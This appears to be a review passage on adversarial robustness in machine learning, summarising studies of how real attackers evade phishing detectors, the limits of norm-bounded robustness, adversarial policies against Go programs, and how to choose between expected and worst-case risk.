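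Testing at a single ε also hides differences between networks. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) note that a network that resists every change just smaller than ε and one that resists none can both have a robust accuracy of 0% at ε. They recommend estimating the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, which distinguishes the two. The choice of measure also has legal consequences, because Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and Siedel and colleagues saw no standard way to measure robustness.

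### How attackers evade deployed detectors

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that analyses screenshots of web pages. They considered the 40 domains that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 of that month's pages, which it passed to human analysts. Two of the researchers inspected these screenshots until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, which took 4,600 screenshots.

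The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages. They restyled the company's name on 25, blurred the logo on 23, cropped part of the page on 20, and left the name out on 16. The counts for all 11 tricks add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that the attackers computed gradients to make any of these changes, but concede that only the attackers could confirm it.

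The study could easily have missed small-ε attacks. It covers only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it excludes fully successful attacks, which make a detector confident that the page is harmless. The researchers also judged the screenshots by eye, and a change of 8/255 is hard to see. Although the study is good evidence that attackers use crude methods with some success, it is weak evidence that they use nothing else.

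A phishing page also has to fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 235 people to tell legitimate pages from ordinary phishing pages, and another 235 to tell legitimate pages from phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Some of the evasive pages came from Apruzzese and colleagues' collection, and the team made the rest with four kinds of alteration. Three of the four kinds fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing did. Participants tended to overlook a new background image, which changes much of the screen, but noticed added typos, which change very little of it. The norm of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether a victim will notice it.

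Participants recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so attackers may be giving up some persuasiveness to get past the detector. All of them knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual.

Attackers without gradients can still find worst cases. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to modify the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but seven detectors rated them harmless. The contestants saw only each detector's estimated probability of phishing. Four teams succeeded on all 70 combinations of page and detector, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. Robust accuracy on these ten pages was therefore 0%, with the allowed perturbations defined by the page's appearance rather than by a norm. Researchers often use query counts to measure how much effort an attack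 takes, but they are a poor measure of it. The winning team of two used the fewest queries but took until the last of the 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608 queries.

Wide use does not make a detector hard to evade. Google's phishing detector produced over 3.5 million browser warnings a week in July 2022. A page has to get past two classifiers to evade it, and Miao et al. (2023) found that a technique published against an older version of the detector still defeated one of the two.

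The classifier is often only one of several obstacles to an attacker. Facebook's spam defence, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, first looks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and finally classifies the content. Blocked attackers usually cannot tell which layer stopped them, and the first layer hinders the rapid queries that many attacks need. The content classifier's adversarial risk can therefore be much higher than the share of attacks that get through the whole system. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) likewise criticises research that studies models in isolation from the pipelines around them.

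### Gaps in the incident record

Public records contain few attacks of the kind researchers study. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such counts are probably too low, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed, a company that notices one has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a person who reports one may not use the researchers' terms.

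Surveys of practitioners have a similar weakness. They measure concern, and an organisation that does not look for adversarial examples is unlikely to find any. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five studies from 2020 to 2022. In one, a survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about manipulated training data. Another found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. When interviewers asked practitioners about countermeasures, the general response was "Why do so?"

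There may also be good economic reasons for the lack of concern. The head of AI at the security company Sophos argued that optimising an adversarial example costs attackers little compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without recognisable traces, and that many simpler attacks already get through.

Newer papers have added little field evidence on this question. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese and co-authors for the claim that nobody has identified a real attacker who uses gradients. The 2026 paper adds that outsiders cannot see an intrusion detector's gradients and have little opportunity to query it.

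However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can run much the same search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best ones.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

Robustness within one perturbation set guarantees little about robustness within another. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network is correct everywhere within 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm, this guarantees a radius of only 8/255, about 0.031, because a larger change could fall entirely on one pixel value and exceed the ℓ∞ limit. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, about 16 times as large. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel usually puts it outside both sets, because pixel values range from 0 to 1 and those along a black-and-white edge change by 1, though few people would notice the shift.

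Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, leaving every digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, with a median of six queries and no other access to the network. An ℓ∞ ball big enough to contain these changes would also contain images of other digits, so a better defence within the 0.3 limit would be unlikely to stop them.

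Adversarial training for small perturbations has mixed effects on how well networks handle natural corruptions. Yin and colleagues found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that it helps with corruptions that vary from pixel to pixel, such as noise, but makes networks worse at handling those that vary slowly across the image, such as fog or a change of contrast. An average over many corruptions can hide this trade-off.

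*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested adversarial training with PGD and randomised smoothing against three well-known physical attacks, including stickers on stop signs and patterned spectacle frames. Both defences gave very limited protection. Networks trained on images with a small adversarial rectangle pasted in resisted the attacks much better. Adversarial training can therefore help against stickers if its perturbation set resembles them.

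### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs can be tested against opponents that are not limited to perturbations of size ε. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs beat the adversary easily. It wins by steering the game towards circular groups of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudges. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

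KataGo's results against ordinary opponents correspond to a low expected risk. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on how often the best possible opponent would win. Gilmer and colleagues' objection to artificial perturbation sets does not apply here, because the adversary makes only legal moves.

Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences. Some of them stopped the known attacks, so the team trained new adversaries against each defended program:

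| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built positions that expose the weakness | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the circular attack, so the defended programs had learned to resist particular versions of it but still had the underlying weakness. Defence should be relatively easy in Go, because the rules are exact and the programs can practise without limit. The results show that a program with superhuman average performance can still lose almost every game to a weak player who knows the attack, though they do not give a failure rate for classifiers.

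### Choosing between the two risks

Expected risk is the better objective when nobody chooses inputs to cause errors and each error does limited harm that someone can put right. For a program that sorts holiday photographs, for example, lowering adversarial risk would leave users worse off if it caused more everyday errors.

With an opponent, the choice depends partly on how often the opponent appears. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, the overall error rate is

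(1 − q) × clean error + q × error under attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a clean error of 6.32% and an error of 26.29% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary network has a clean error of 0.5%, and its error under attack is probably close to 100%. The robust network then has the lower overall error if more than 7.3% of inputs are attacked. This threshold falls to 0.8% if an error under attack counts ten times as much as an ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for other networks, with a threshold of 7.1%.

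These thresholds assume that attackers stay within the ε-ball. If they use larger changes that defeat both networks, the ordinary network is better at every q below 100%. The error under AutoAttack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so the true threshold may be higher. q can also rise, since attackers will attack more often once they find a profitable attack.

Rare, severe failures can matter even without an adversary. Uesato and colleagues note that robustness matters most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few failures are far worse than the rest. Suppose that ordinary errors have a loss of 1 each and occur on 2% of inputs, while one input in a million causes a failure with a loss of a million. The expected loss is 1.02, but a test set of 10,000 inputs will almost always contain no such failure, so the estimated loss will be about 0.02. Someone who can tolerate such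 failures needs a better estimate of the expected loss, but if even one is unacceptable, the relevant measure is worst-case risk.

Designers can sometimes make a classifier's errors less harmful without changing the classifier or lowering its adversarial risk. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, so that the owner notices a hidden one. If a car slows down at any junction where it detects no sign, missing a stop sign causes only a short delay.
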